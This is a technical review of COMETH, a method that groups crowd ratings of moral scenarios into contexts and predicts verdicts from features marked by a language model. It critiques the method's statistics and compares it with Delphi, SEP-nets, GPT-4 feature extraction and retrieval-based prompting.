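Contexts shift as they gain scenarios, and two of them may end up close together. After each new scenario, COMETH therefore compares every pair of contexts for that core action. It uses a variant of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions lie from their combined average. For contexts with distributions $P$ and $Q$ and sizes $N_P$ and $N_Q$,

$$D_{swJS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(Q, M), \qquad M = \frac{N_P P + N_Q Q}{N_P + N_Q}.$$

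Morlat and colleagues call it semi-weighted because the sizes affect the average $M$ but not the two halves of the sum. If the result is below 0.03, they merge the two contexts.

Merging can repair some bad splits. In the example with one dissenting rater, if the unanimous context contains a single scenario, the merging divergence is about 0.021 and the two contexts merge immediately. If it contains ten scenarios, the divergence is about 0.047 and the contexts stay separate.

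This follows from the formula. When two distributions are fairly close, the merging divergence is about a quarter of the ordinary Kullback-Leibler divergence for contexts of equal size, and about half when one context is much larger. A merging threshold of 0.03 therefore corresponds to an ordinary divergence of about 0.12 for contexts of equal size, but only about 0.06 for a large context and a small one. A scenario that just missed joining a large context will usually not merge with it straight afterwards. The weighting preserves a diversity of contexts, as the researchers wanted, but it also preserves contexts that formed by accident.

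### Thresholds tuned on a thousand ratings

The thresholds 0.12 and 0.03 determine how many contexts COMETH finds. To choose them, the researchers made up five typical judgment distributions, including an evenly balanced one, and drew 30 artificial scenarios from each. They then ran the learner with many pairs of thresholds and looked for the pair that came closest to recovering the original five distributions.

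One of their measures was the earth mover's distance, the least total movement along the scale from blame to support needed to turn one set of shares into another. For the farmer and his context, it is 0.097. They combined this distance with penalties for finding the wrong number of contexts and for mixing scenarios from different sources. With settings of 0.12 and 0.03, the learner recovered all five distributions perfectly. They call 0.03 the ideal merging threshold, although a caption in the same appendix gives the best range as 0.005 to 0.02.

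Each artificial scenario had 1,000 ratings, so the observed shares almost exactly matched the true ones, but each real scenario has about 17. The learner cannot account for this difference because the divergence depends only on the shares, not on the number of people who gave ratings.

*Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) explains a standard result for how large the divergence should be by chance. If $n$ people answer a question with $k$ options, and $P$ is the true distribution and $\hat{P}$ the observed one, then $2n D_{KL}(\hat{P}, P)$ approaches a chi-square distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom as $n$ grows. The following application to COMETH is not in either paper.

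With three answers there are two degrees of freedom. That chi-square distribution has a mean of 2, so the expected divergence is about

$$\frac{2}{2n} = \frac{1}{17} \approx 0.059.$$

The probability that it exceeds a value $x$ is $e^{-x/2}$. The chance of a divergence above 0.12 is therefore about

$$e^{-n \times 0.12} = e^{-2.04} \approx 0.13.$$

So even if a scenario's true distribution were exactly the average of its context, about one panel in eight would produce ratings that miss the threshold. For 1,000 ratings the same formula gives $e^{-120}$, which is effectively zero, so the tuning exercise could not have revealed the problem. The farmer's 0.056 is about what chance would produce.

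The chi-square result is a limit for large samples, and 17 is not large. Agrawal (2019), in *Finite-Sample Concentration of the Multinomial in Relative Entropy*, gives bounds that hold for any sample size, but they are too loose to check the 13% estimate. They guarantee only that the average divergence is at most 0.111 and that the probability of a divergence above 0.12 is at most 99.96%. For a particular distribution, one can calculate the exact probability by adding up the probabilities of all possible panels whose divergence exceeds 0.12. If the population divides evenly among the three answers, this happens in about 17% of panels of 17, so the chi-square estimate of 13% seems roughly right but somewhat low in that case.

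For a core action with 50 scenarios, 13% is six or seven scenarios. Not all of them would start new contexts, because some may by chance fall close to another existing context and join it by mistake. But the calculation assumes that the context's average is already accurate, which is not true early on. When a context contains only one scenario, both sides of the comparison are noisy, and two scenarios with the same true distribution would miss the threshold about $e^{-1.02} \approx 36\%$ of the time. Some of COMETH's contexts probably exist only because of who happened to be in the panel, though the published figures don't show how many.

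### The researchers' own checks

Morlat and colleagues tested whether noise creates spurious contexts. They took one of the five distributions at a time, added random noise to its shares, and found that the learner formed a single context in every case. But this noise was smaller than the typical sampling error in the survey. They drew it from a uniform distribution of size 0.10, so it moved a share by at most 0.10 before rescaling, while the standard error for a true share of one third with 17 raters is 0.11.

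A first, coarse search found good results for joining thresholds from 0.10 to 0.20 and merging thresholds from 0.01 to 0.10, which suggests that the exact values matter little when the shares are accurate. They matter more with 17 ratings. By the same approximation, the chance of wrongly keeping a scenario out of a group is then 18% at a joining threshold of 0.10 and 3% at 0.20.

They also report that COMETH's groups are much more stable than those from K-means, which change with the random starting positions. This stability helps anyone who wants to interpret the groups, but getting the same groups from repeated runs on one set of ratings doesn't show that another panel's ratings would produce them too. A method with no randomness would return the same groups on every run, including any that arose by chance.

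Earlier work on grouping items by their ratings offers a better test. In *Neighborhood-based Pooling for Population-level Label Distribution Learning*, Weerasooriya, Liu and Homan (2020) studied collections that often have only five or ten ratings per item, including one of 2,000 tweets about jobs. They pooled the ratings of items with similar distributions, assuming that such items may be samples from a common source. To choose the number of groups, they generated 1,000 artificial datasets with the same number of items and ratings per item as the real one, then looked for the number at which real and artificial data fitted the groups about equally well.

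One could easily do the same for COMETH by drawing 17 ratings per artificial scenario instead of 1,000 and repeating the threshold search. The best joining threshold would probably be higher. A value of 0.27 would reduce wrongful rejections to about 1%, but it would also group together more scenarios that people judge differently.

### Comparison with K-means

Morlat and colleagues compared the Probabilistic Context Learner with K-means applied to the judgment distributions, using the silhouette score to set the number of groups for each core action. This K-means step is separate from the one that sorts the texts. They calculated the share of scenarios whose majority label fits the overall distribution of their group.

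| Core action | K-means: match | K-means: groups | COMETH: match | COMETH: contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 94% | 2 | 90% | 4 |
| Killing to protect | 78% | 4 | 94% | 5 |
| Lying out of self-interest | 92% | 3 | 92% | 5 |
| Lying to support someone | 96% | 3 | 78% | 6 |
| Stealing | 84% | 2 | 86% | 6 |
| Illegal protest | 96% | 2 | 98% | 6 |
| Average match, total groups | 90.0% | 16 | 89.7% | 32 |

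Every percentage is even, as it would be with exactly 50 scenarios per core action. The researchers therefore probably used the intended core actions here rather than the imperfect groups from the first stage. If so, the first stage's errors do not affect these results.

These rates come from ratings that are already known, so they are not predictions, but they indicate how much the grouping reduces accuracy. Even if COMETH placed every new scenario in the right context, answering with that context's most common label would be wrong about one time in ten.

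COMETH has twice as many groups as K-means but matches no more of the majority labels. Smaller groups would normally fit better, since 50 groups of one scenario each would match perfectly. For lying to support someone, COMETH's six contexts matched 39 scenarios, while the three K-means groups matched 48. This is probably because two answers are nearly tied in some of those contexts, so scenarios with similar shares of each answer have different majority labels.

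Morlat and colleagues accept that the match is about the same, but argue for COMETH because k-means often groups scenarios that 40% of participants considered immoral with scenarios that 80% did. They regard these as clearly different reactions. The difference is detectable even in small panels, since with 17 raters per scenario it is about 2.6 standard errors. It also matters in practice, because a filter might reasonably allow an act when 40% object and block it when 80% do. A gap between 40% and 55% is less than one standard error, so it is weak grounds for a separate context.

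The comparison is a little unfair to K-means. The researchers used the silhouette score to choose the number of groups, which gave two to four, but they could have set K-means to produce four to six, as COMETH did. They could also have made it more stable by running it from many starting positions and keeping the best result, which is common practice. The table therefore shows more about how choosing the number of groups by silhouette score affects the results than about which method is better.

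A stronger competitor would be a multinomial mixture model, which treats the ratings in each group as random draws from one distribution, so it accounts for the number of raters. Weerasooriya and colleagues compared such a model with K-means on three questions about the job tweets. The mean divergence between the group distributions and the items' own ratings was 0.15 to 0.35 for the mixture model and 0.72 to 1.22 for K-means. On pictures of facial expressions, which had 23 ratings each, K-means did slightly better (0.049 against 0.080). These results fit the idea that modelling ratings as random draws helps most when there are few of them, though the two datasets also differ in other ways.

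They also tried a neighbourhood method, which gives each item its own pool instead of assigning it to a fixed group. The pool contains every item within a chosen divergence of it. The farmer's distribution would then be an average over all the scenarios that people judged much as they judged his, regardless of the order in which they arrived, and a scenario halfway between two contexts would not be forced into one. On the job tweets, the resulting targets were easier for predictors to learn than those from the fixed groups. This was partly because the pools were so large, typically more than a quarter of the data, that many items ended up with nearly the same distribution.

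COMETH needs distinct groups because its next stage describes what the scenarios in each context have in common, so that it can assign a new scenario to a context without needing ratings for it. Having more contexts makes these descriptions more specific but leaves fewer scenarios to base each one on. COMETH's 32 contexts average about nine scenarios each, compared with about 19 for the 16 K-means groups.

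## Predicting the judgment of a new scenario from its features

COMETH sorts scenarios into moral contexts by their ratings. A new scenario has no ratings, so Morlat and colleagues built a generalisation module that guesses its context from the text. A language model describes each context with a few contextual features and marks which of them each scenario has. A small statistical model then chooses the context that best fits the new scenario's features, and the module predicts the most common answer in that context.

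### Describing each context

The language model handles one core action at a time. It receives the scenarios for that action, already sorted into contexts, and proposes five features for each context. The prompts require noun phrases of two to five words about observable things, such as the participants or the tools, and forbid moral terms such as "unfair". Each feature must apply to several scenarios in its context and should describe that context better than the others. The researchers tried three prompts. One gives only the rules, one makes the model list candidates before choosing among them, and one adds an invented example in which a group of "survival thefts" gets features such as "food theft" and a group of "luxury thefts" gets features such as "boutique setting".

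The same model then marks every scenario 1 or 0 on every feature, including those it proposed for other contexts. The prompts assume five contexts, which makes 25 features, and the published list for stealing has 25. (The comparison with K-means counted six contexts for stealing, so the two results may come from different runs.)

A 0 can mean either that a feature is known to be absent or that the text doesn't make clear whether it is present. The paper gives "consent expressed by the victim" as an example of a feature. A patient who refused euthanasia and a patient whose wishes aren't mentioned would both get a 0, although raters would probably judge the two cases very differently.

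### Scoring a scenario against the contexts

Each context has a profile, which records how common each feature is among its scenarios and also takes the context's size into account. A scenario gets a high score for a context if its marks fit the profile. Morlat and colleagues describe the score in words, as a log-likelihood with a learned weight for each feature. The following formula is a reconstruction from that description:

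$$s_c = \sum_j w_j\left[x_j \log f_{jc} + (1-x_j)\log(1-f_{jc})\right].$$

Here $x_j$ is the scenario's mark on feature $j$, $f_{jc}$ is the profile value of that feature in context $c$, and $w_j$ is the feature's weight. If 80% of the scenarios in a context involve urgent need, then, ignoring the adjustment for size, a new scenario with urgent need gets $\log 0.8 \approx -0.22$ for this feature, and one without it gets $\log 0.2 \approx -1.61$. A weight of zero removes the feature. The actual formula may differ in detail, because some published scores are positive, and this version can produce positive scores only if some weights are negative.

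A softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

The researchers train the module by looking for weights that give high probability to the training scenarios' known contexts, which were determined from the ratings. The penalty for one scenario is the negative log-likelihood, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the module gives to the known context. It is 0.11 when $p$ is 0.9 and 2.30 when $p$ is 0.1, so confident mistakes are penalised most. The researchers also add an L2 penalty, a multiple of the sum of the squared weights, which keeps a weight small unless a larger one improves the fit by more than it increases this penalty. With 25 features and only 48 training scenarios, a feature that occurs in a single scenario could otherwise get an extreme weight just for fitting that scenario. The module then predicts the contexts of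 the two scenarios held out in that round of cross-validation.

Some contexts may exist only because of who happened to be on the panels. Nothing in the scenario texts will reliably identify such a context, so the module will either fail on the scenarios in that context or learn a coincidental pattern in their texts.

### The farmer's scores

Morlat and colleagues report scores for five contexts of the scenario in which a farmer shot a stranger near his barn. The probabilities in the last column are calculated from those scores by dividing each exponential by the sum of the exponentials, about 7.36.

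| Context | Score $s$ | $e^s$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.020 | 2.773 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.437 | 1.548 | 0.21 |
| 3 | −0.273 | 0.761 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.740 | 2.096 | 0.28 |
| 5 | −1.685 | 0.185 | 0.03 |

The first context is the most probable of the five, but its probability is only 0.38. The fourth context is only 0.28 points behind, and a single feature could easily make that much difference. The language model marked the feature "armed attacker" as present, although the text never says that the stranger had a weapon. If that mark favoured the first context over the fourth by more than 0.28 points, the choice of context depended on a detail that the language model had added to the story.

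COMETH would choose the same context without the softmax, because the context with the highest score also has the highest probability. The probabilities are used in training and also indicate how confident the choice is, but the final prediction leaves out that confidence. A context chosen with a probability of 0.38 and one chosen with 0.98 both yield only "support" or "blame". Morlat and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that calibrated uncertainty, or an option to abstain, would better reflect how ambiguous moral judgments are.

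### The right context and the right label

Doubt about the context matters less if the most likely contexts share the same most common answer. If people mostly supported the act in both the first and fourth contexts, for example, support would have a probability of at least 0.66 for the farmer. The module can therefore predict the majority label even when it chooses the wrong context. It can also miss the label after choosing the right context, because in about one scenario in ten the majority label differs from the most common answer in that scenario's context.

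In one test, the researchers showed how far the two kinds of success can diverge. They replaced the language model's features with the ones they had assigned by hand when writing the scenarios, then measured both.

| Core action | Context identified | Label predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 62% | 90% |
| Killing to protect | 36% | 44% |
| Lying out of self-interest | 8% | 20% |
| Lying to support someone | 14% | 32% |
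| Stealing | 38% | 74% |
| Illegal protest | 68% | 94% |

For stealing, the module identified the context of 19 scenarios out of 50 but predicted the label of 37. COMETH's contexts for stealing fit 86% of the majority labels, so the 19 well-placed scenarios probably account for about 16 of the correct labels. The other 21 must come from the 31 misplaced scenarios, which means that roughly two thirds of the scenarios in the wrong context still got the right label. (This calculation is not in the paper, and it assumes that the 86% also holds for the scenarios that the module placed correctly.)

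In the paper's most impressive result, the module identified the context 82% of the time on a separate set of 50 thefts, with GPT-4 extracting the features. Three standard classifiers trained on the same kind of data did much worse: a support vector machine reached 54%, logistic regression 46% and a random forest 40%. These percentages measure how often the context was identified, so they can't be compared with the share of labels that COMETH or a directly prompted language model predicts correctly.

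The module's lead of 14 scenarios over the best classifier is large for a set of 50. The module may do better because it has fewer weights to learn. With 25 features and five contexts, a model like the formula above has 25 weights, while a logistic regression usually has one for each combination of feature and context, or 125 in total. But if the context profiles also counted the two held-out scenarios, part of the lead would come from information that would not be available for a new scenario.

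### What the weights and the features contribute

Morlat and colleagues also ran the module without learning any weights, using only how often each feature occurs in each context. The mean alignment rates for the nine combinations of three language models and three prompts ranged from 0.17 to 0.40, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the full module. Eight of the nine were below one third, the expected rate for random guessing among three labels, so the unweighted score seems to systematically favour the wrong contexts. Overlapping features may partly explain this, since a single fact can count several times without weights.

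The results with hand-made features are less clear. These features averaged 59% over all six core actions, about the same as the language model's features. They did better on illegal protest (94%, compared with at most 56%) and euthanasia (90%, compared with at most 78%), but worse on killing to protect (44%, compared with at least 82%). Morlat and colleagues take the results for illegal protest and euthanasia as evidence that good features make high alignment possible, which is a fair reading for those two actions. The comparison is not quite even, because the language model chose its features after reading scenarios that the ratings had already sorted.

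The module did worst on self-interested lies. With hand-made features, it identified the context of only 4 of the 50 scenarios, fewer than the roughly 10 expected from random guessing among five contexts. Perhaps people's judgments of these lies depend on details such as who was deceived and how much they lost, which the hand-made features may have described too coarsely. The problem could also lie in the contexts themselves. With the language model's features, the module did only a little better on these lies, getting 22% to 38% of the labels right.

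### Narrow and general features

The published list for stealing mixes general descriptions with specific ones. "Urgent need", "personal gain" and "during disaster" could apply to many thefts, while "fruit from stall", "firewood from neighbor", "login credentials" and "smartphone after hours" each seem to describe one or two scenarios.

Narrow features are little help in predicting the judgment of a new scenario. If someone takes baby formula from a pharmacy, for example, features about fruit, firewood or login credentials are irrelevant, and the prediction depends on the few general features that apply, such as "urgent need". Narrow features can also mislead during cross-validation. If only one scenario involves fruit from a stall, holding it out leaves the module with no data on how that feature affects judgments.

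COMETH groups scenarios into contexts by how raters judged them, which makes narrow features likely. For example, a father who steals food for his starving children and a soldier who takes rations from enemy camps belong to the same context, though their stories have little in common besides hungry people and a need for food. The prompt requires five features that are shared within the context and rare outside it, so the language model may have to use incidental details.

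Several of the language model's marks for these two thefts clearly go beyond the text, which is a further problem. The model gave the father eight features, including "fruit from stall", "snacks from cafeteria", "from neighbors" and "from warehouses", though the published description says only that he stole food. It gave the soldier "winter essentials" and "during disaster". Morlat and colleagues nevertheless consider the marks consistent with what a human would give.

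Such marks can still be useful for prediction. If the model marks every theft of food as "fruit from stall", the feature indicates food, and its weight may be reasonable. But its name no longer describes what it measures, and a researcher who reads the weights as an explanation would wrongly conclude that people care about fruit stalls. The weights are easier to interpret when the features are general. In the euthanasia results, for instance, the feature "explicit consent only" makes a scenario more likely to be assigned to a context that people mostly supported.

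### Asking people for the features

Psychologists have also built models that predict moral judgments from explicit features, often choosing the features from a theory of how people judge. The 2024 journal version of Awad and colleagues' study of cutting in line added a prediction test. It used the answers of 301 people, each of whom judged cases set at a deli, a bathroom or an airport. Participants said whether cutting was acceptable and rated how much better or worse off it would make the person cutting, the first, middle and last person in line, and the whole line. They also rated how much better or worse off everyone would be if all people in that situation did the same, and how likely the situation was to occur.

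The resulting model, a SEP-net (for scenario, evaluation and preference), predicts one person's yes or no from that person's estimates. In its simpler version it works roughly like this:

1. For each kind of estimate, the model divides the training answers about a given reason for cutting into four groups, from the lowest estimates to the highest.
2. It finds the group that the new person's estimate belongs to and takes that group's more common verdict as one vote.
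3. It repeats this for six kinds of estimate and predicts the majority verdict. The more common verdict at that location breaks ties.

The prediction doesn't use the seventh estimate, the benefit to the person cutting in line, because it had no detectable influence on the verdicts. This is surprising, since most people would let a diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar go first, apparently because of that need. The estimate most closely related to the verdicts was what would happen if everyone did the same.

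The SEP-net was right 78.7% of the time in five-fold cross-validation. XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, had the same accuracy, although the journal article presents the SEP-net's result as better than standard machine learning. In a 2025 summary, Awad and colleagues more accurately described the result as a match. The SEP-net trained about five times faster than XGBoost, in 22 milliseconds instead of 109.

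Its task is also quite different from COMETH's. The model uses earlier verdicts about the same reason for cutting, so it has none to use when the reason is new. It also needs the person's own estimates of the consequences, and anyone collecting those could ask for the verdict directly. The study is more informative about which considerations are associated with people's judgments than about predicting judgments of an unfamiliar case.

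### Language models as feature readers

A language model can supply the estimates instead. Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, tested this with GPT-4 by comparing three methods on the 148 scenarios about queues, property damage and a ban on jumping into a pool. In the first, GPT-4 proposed the features, chose a scale for each and rated every scenario, and a linear regression predicted the human judgments from the ratings. In the second, the features came from psychological studies. The third used the same features as the second but, where possible, replaced the regression with a formula from those studies.

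One such formula concerns Hank, whom a stranger offers money to damage his neighbour's property without permission. The predicted probability that people find this acceptable is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(\text{offer}-\beta\,\text{comp})}},$$

where "comp" is the cost of reversing the damage, $\beta$ is how heavily that cost counts against the offer, and $\gamma$ is how sharply opinion changes around the break-even point. If $\beta$ were 2 and the damage cost \$400 to repair, half of the people would accept it at an offer of \$800. GPT-4 only has to read the two amounts from the story or estimate them. This is more flexible than COMETH's yes-or-no marks, since a broken window and a burned house can get different values. When GPT-4 could not determine a feature, it could also answer "n/a", and the regression then used the average value instead of treating the feature as absent.

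The three methods predicted 83 to 84% of the verdicts correctly, and GPT-4 also reached 84% when the researchers asked it directly for the verdict. The features helped much more in predicting the share of people who found an act acceptable, reducing the average error from 0.29 to about 0.10. Part of that improvement probably comes from the regression, which was fitted to human judgments that GPT-4 was not given. The main text describes no held-out scenarios for this test, so the methods may also be less accurate on new scenarios.

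Accuracy rose to 88% when people's own estimates replaced GPT-4's in the psychological models. A second experiment, about a fishing community where a powerful new hook does no harm if a few people use it but destroys the fish population if too many do, suggests why. GPT-4's estimates of the consequences matched the experimenters' figures exactly, whereas people's estimates already fell as the number of users approached the dangerous threshold. Although GPT-4's estimates were more accurate, they predicted people's judgments less accurately, with an average error of 0.13 instead of 0.06. Asking GPT-4 directly gave a much larger error of 0.44.

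A feature extractor for moral prediction should therefore reproduce what raters believe about a scenario, including their mistakes. The criticism of the "armed attacker" mark is weaker if most raters also imagined that the stranger approaching the barn had a gun, because the mark would then match their assumption, even though the text did not support it. COMETH's survey had no question about what people had assumed.

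### Finding the features that are missing

Kwon and colleagues found that the features GPT-4 proposed overlapped considerably with those from psychology, but a list from either source may be incomplete. With enough data, researchers can look for missing features. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) did this with about 15 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose whom a self-driving car should kill when it can't save everyone.

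Their starting model gives each side of the road a value:

$$V = \sum_{t} n_t\,u_t + \sum_{k} b_k\,\lambda_k.$$

The first sum multiplies the number $n_t$ of each type of character, such as girls, doctors or dogs, by the learned value $u_t$ of saving one. The second sum adds the effects $\lambda_k$ of two principles, where $b_k$ is 1 if the principle applies to that side and 0 otherwise. One principle counts against saving a side if the car would have to swerve to do so, and the other counts against saving people who are crossing illegally. A softmax over the two sides' values gives the probability of saving each side. The model has 22 parameters.

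The researchers compared a simple model with a neural network that had over 3,000 parameters and received the same facts. The simple model predicted better when both had little training data, but the network overtook it as the data grew. The network had evidently learned regularities that the simple model lacked, and the researchers used the network to look for them.

The obvious method would have been to examine the dilemmas where the simple model was furthest from people's answers. But those errors include noise. If $y$ is the observed answer, $f$ the true tendency and $g$ the model's prediction, the expected squared error is

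$$\mathbb{E}[(y-g)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(f-g)^2] + \sigma^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. In the dilemma with the largest error, over 99% of 649 people had apparently chosen to kill four humans instead of a dog and three cats. The simple model and the network both predicted the opposite, so the data were probably wrong. The researchers therefore looked for dilemmas where the simple model disagreed with the network. This led them to add features for differences between the two groups, such as age and sex, which closed much of the gap. They also identified three more specific effects, including one they call criminal dehumanization, and confirmed them in new experiments.

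Adding every possible combination of features would have been impractical, since there are more than 11,000 three-way combinations alone. COMETH has a smaller version of the same problem. Its features probably interact, because "during disaster" is likely to make people more lenient toward someone who takes food and harsher toward someone who takes laptops to sell. A score that adds up the features one at a time can't express this directly, although separate contexts for the two kinds of theft could partly make up for it. COMETH's 25 features for stealing form 300 pairs, and 50 scenarios are far too few to learn a weight for each pair or to train a network from scratch to identify which pairs matter.

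## Training or prompting a language model to give the judgment directly

COMETH works out features and a moral context before it predicts a verdict. A language model can instead predict the judgment directly from the scenario's text, without anyone specifying what matters. Researchers either ask the model without showing it any ratings, put a few rated examples in the prompt, retrieve rated cases that resemble the new one, or fine-tune the model on a large collection of judgments. Asking without examples requires ratings only for testing, while fine-tuning may use more than a million.

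### Asking without examples

The simplest prompt asks for a one-word verdict. With a model that has had no training in following requests, researchers can instead check which verdict makes the most probable text. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, did this with GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. They combined the description of an act with a phrase for each possible verdict and chose the verdict that gave the lowest perplexity. For a text of $n$ words or pieces of words, this is

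$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right),$$

which is low when each word is probable given the words before it. GPT-3 chose the right one of three labels (good, discretionary or bad) for 41.7% of the acts. Always giving the most frequent label would have scored 40.6%.

Newer models do much better than that, but they still differ systematically from people. In *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2025) gave five models 847 posts from the Reddit forum that Lourie and colleagues also used. The models were more lenient than the forum's users, and translating the posts into another language changed the models' verdicts.

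Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a test in which two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, predicted 940 people's average ratings of 60 situations. The predictions correlated highly with the human averages but were clearly off for 52 of the situations. A correlation only measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so a model that rated every act exactly one point too harshly would have a perfect correlation of 1 even though every rating was wrong. An error that regular would be easy to correct with a few dozen human ratings.

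Direct prompting is quick and inexpensive, and Morlat and colleagues use it as the baseline for COMETH. Its main drawback is that nobody has chosen whose judgments the model reproduces. Corrections are also crude. Adding "judge more strictly" to the prompt, for example, could affect every scenario, including those the model already judged as people do.

### Showing the model rated cases

A few rated examples in the prompt give the model some information about how a particular group of raters uses the labels. Jiang and colleagues found that 3 examples raised GPT-3's accuracy on the three labels from 41.7% to 50.0%, but 30 examples did no better, at 49.9%. On a second task, judging whether a moral statement was right, accuracy rose from 68.1% with no examples to 74.5% with 3 and 82.2% with 30. More than 30 examples would not have fitted into GPT-3's prompt, which had room for about 2,000 words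 or pieces of words. Current models accept far longer prompts, so all 300 COMETH scenarios and their judgment distributions would fit into one.

However, fixed examples may have little relevance to a new case. *Context is Key* (Boraske and Burns, 2025) therefore selects examples for each new conflict from a collection of about 50,000 from the Reddit forum. It uses embeddings to find the most relevant posts, then gives them to the model one at a time so that the model can refine its judgment after each. With GPT-4o, this method reached 83% accuracy and did better than direct prompting. It also reduced the rate of toxic responses from 22.53% to almost zero.

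The 83% is less impressive than it looks. Boraske and Burns also report a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.469. For two labels, with $TP$ and $TN$ the correct positive and negative predictions and $FP$ and $FN$ the wrong ones, this is

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

It is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing, even when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose that the forum blamed the author in 200 of 1,000 posts, and that a system found 115 of these but wrongly blamed 85 other authors. It would be right 830 times, and its coefficient would be

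$$\frac{115\times 715 - 85\times 85}{\sqrt{200\times 200\times 800\times 800}} = \frac{75{,}000}{160{,}000} \approx 0.469.$$

These counts are invented to match the published scores, and other counts would match too. But in this example, a system that never blamed anyone would also be right 80% of the time.

Retrieval is the easiest of the four methods to correct. If the model misjudges a type of conflict, a researcher can add rated cases of that type or remove misleading ones without further training. They can also read the retrieved cases, although this doesn't prove that the verdict depended on them. The main weakness is that the search can retrieve a case that has a similar embedding but that people judge very differently.

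### Delphi and the Commonsense Norm Bank

Delphi is the best-known attempt to fine-tune a model on moral judgments at large scale. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues published *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, four years after the first version of the system. The article describes Delphi as a system that predicts the judgments of US participants. The team assembled its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, from five existing datasets.

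| Source | Content | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Rules of thumb about everyday acts | 1,449,134 |
| Moral Stories | Short stories with a moral and an immoral act | 144,000 |
| Scruples | Pairs of acts to compare | 28,296 |
| Social Bias Frames | Posts that may be offensive | 28,242 |
| ETHICS | Short scenarios with a clear answer | 20,948 |
| Total | | 1,670,620 |

About 87% of the examples (1,449,134) come from Social Chemistry, which has only 292,000 rules of thumb. Jiang and colleagues made an average of about five examples from each rule by rephrasing it as a question, adding the situation it came from or reversing its verdict. For instance, they reversed the rule that it is okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend to make the false statement that doing so is wrong, with "no, it's ok" as the correct answer. Because several examples can share a rule, the number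 of separate human judgments is far smaller than 1.7 million. The examples also generally have a single verdict instead of a judgment distribution.

The researchers started from UNICORN, a version of Google's 11-billion-parameter language model T5 with extra training on commonsense questions. Fine-tuning of this kind uses the same penalty as COMETH's module, the negative log-likelihood of the known answer, which here is the verdict in the training data. Four passes through the Norm Bank took about 72 hours on Google's specialised chips. The resulting model gives a class label and a short comment such as "it's rude".

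With only 0.1% of the training examples, or about 1,400, Jiang and colleagues reached an accuracy of 86.9%, compared with 93.2% for the full set. The kind of example also mattered. A random 1% of the data, with both bare acts ("speaking") and acts in a setting ("speaking loudly in a library"), gave 89.7%, while a set seven times as large with only bare acts gave 87.1%. This is encouraging for small collections like COMETH's, which consist entirely of acts in a setting, though even 1,400 examples is several times more than COMETH has.

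### What the 92.8% measures

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi was right on 92.8% of unseen cases from Norm Bank. GPT-3 was right on 60.2% without examples in the prompt and 82.8% with them. Without examples, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached 79.4% and 79.5%. The researchers conclude that general training, even with much alignment work, doesn't fully enable a model to predict moral judgments.

Delphi's 92.8% is not comparable to COMETH's alignment rate. According to the more detailed results in the earlier paper by Jiang and colleagues, it is the average of two scores, 91.2% for acts and 94.3% for moral statements. Both measure how often at least two of three crowd workers found Delphi's comment plausible. This test is generous because someone who would have called an act good might still accept "it's okay" as plausible. Delphi matched the label 80.4% of the time when it had to choose among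 good, discretionary and bad, which is much closer to COMETH's task.

GPT-3's 60.2%, by contrast, is an average of scores for choosing between two labels, so the headline comparison uses a different measure for each model. This understates Delphi's lead, because Delphi averaged 95.8% on the two-label measure. On the three labels, Delphi scored 80.4% and GPT-3 scored 41.7%.

But Delphi had a different large advantage, because it was trained on the same sources that supplied the test questions. It had learned their labelling habits, such as when to call an unremarkable act discretionary instead of good. GPT-4 was not shown these habits when it was prompted without examples. Its score of 79.5% also comes from a model that is now a few generations old. The comparison shows that fine-tuning is a good way to reproduce the judgments in a particular collection, but it is much weaker evidence that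 Delphi understood everyday morality better than GPT-4 did.

### Delphi with added context

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi outside the Norm Bank on 259 situations, which they wrote by taking simple acts and changing the circumstances step by step. For example, Delphi and GPT-3 both disapproved of mowing the lawn at night, but only Delphi accepted it for someone living in the middle of nowhere. Delphi was right in 88.7% of the situations, compared with 75.4% for GPT-3 with three examples in the prompt and 72.6% with 30. The published lead of 16.1 points is over GPT-3 with 30 examples. Delphi's lead over GPT-3 with three examples, which did better, was 13.3 points.

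Jiang and colleagues also tested how Delphi's verdict changed when they added context. It always shifted in the same direction as people's, and in 74.5% of cases the size of the shift matched too. Delphi still got about one label in nine wrong, probably because a shift in the right direction can end at the wrong label.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model to take circumstances into account, at least for short phrases about everyday acts. But the researchers chose the variations they tested, and other variations caused strange mistakes. Delphi called practising the drums okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It called torturing a cat in secret cruel but accepted it "if others don't see it", and it approved of genocide if it created jobs. It had apparently learned that job creation makes an act better, but not how little that counts against mass killing. Such errors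 suggest that fine-tuning may not transfer to unfamiliar cases, even when the model scores well on held-out examples.

### The dispute over averaged judgments

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to building systems that give moral judgments at all, and call them unsafe however accurate they are. They argue that a moral judgment is inherently a claim about how people ought to act, so a system that answers "it's wrong" prescribes behaviour, whatever its builders intended. Delphi derives its prescriptions from the averaged opinions of crowd workers.

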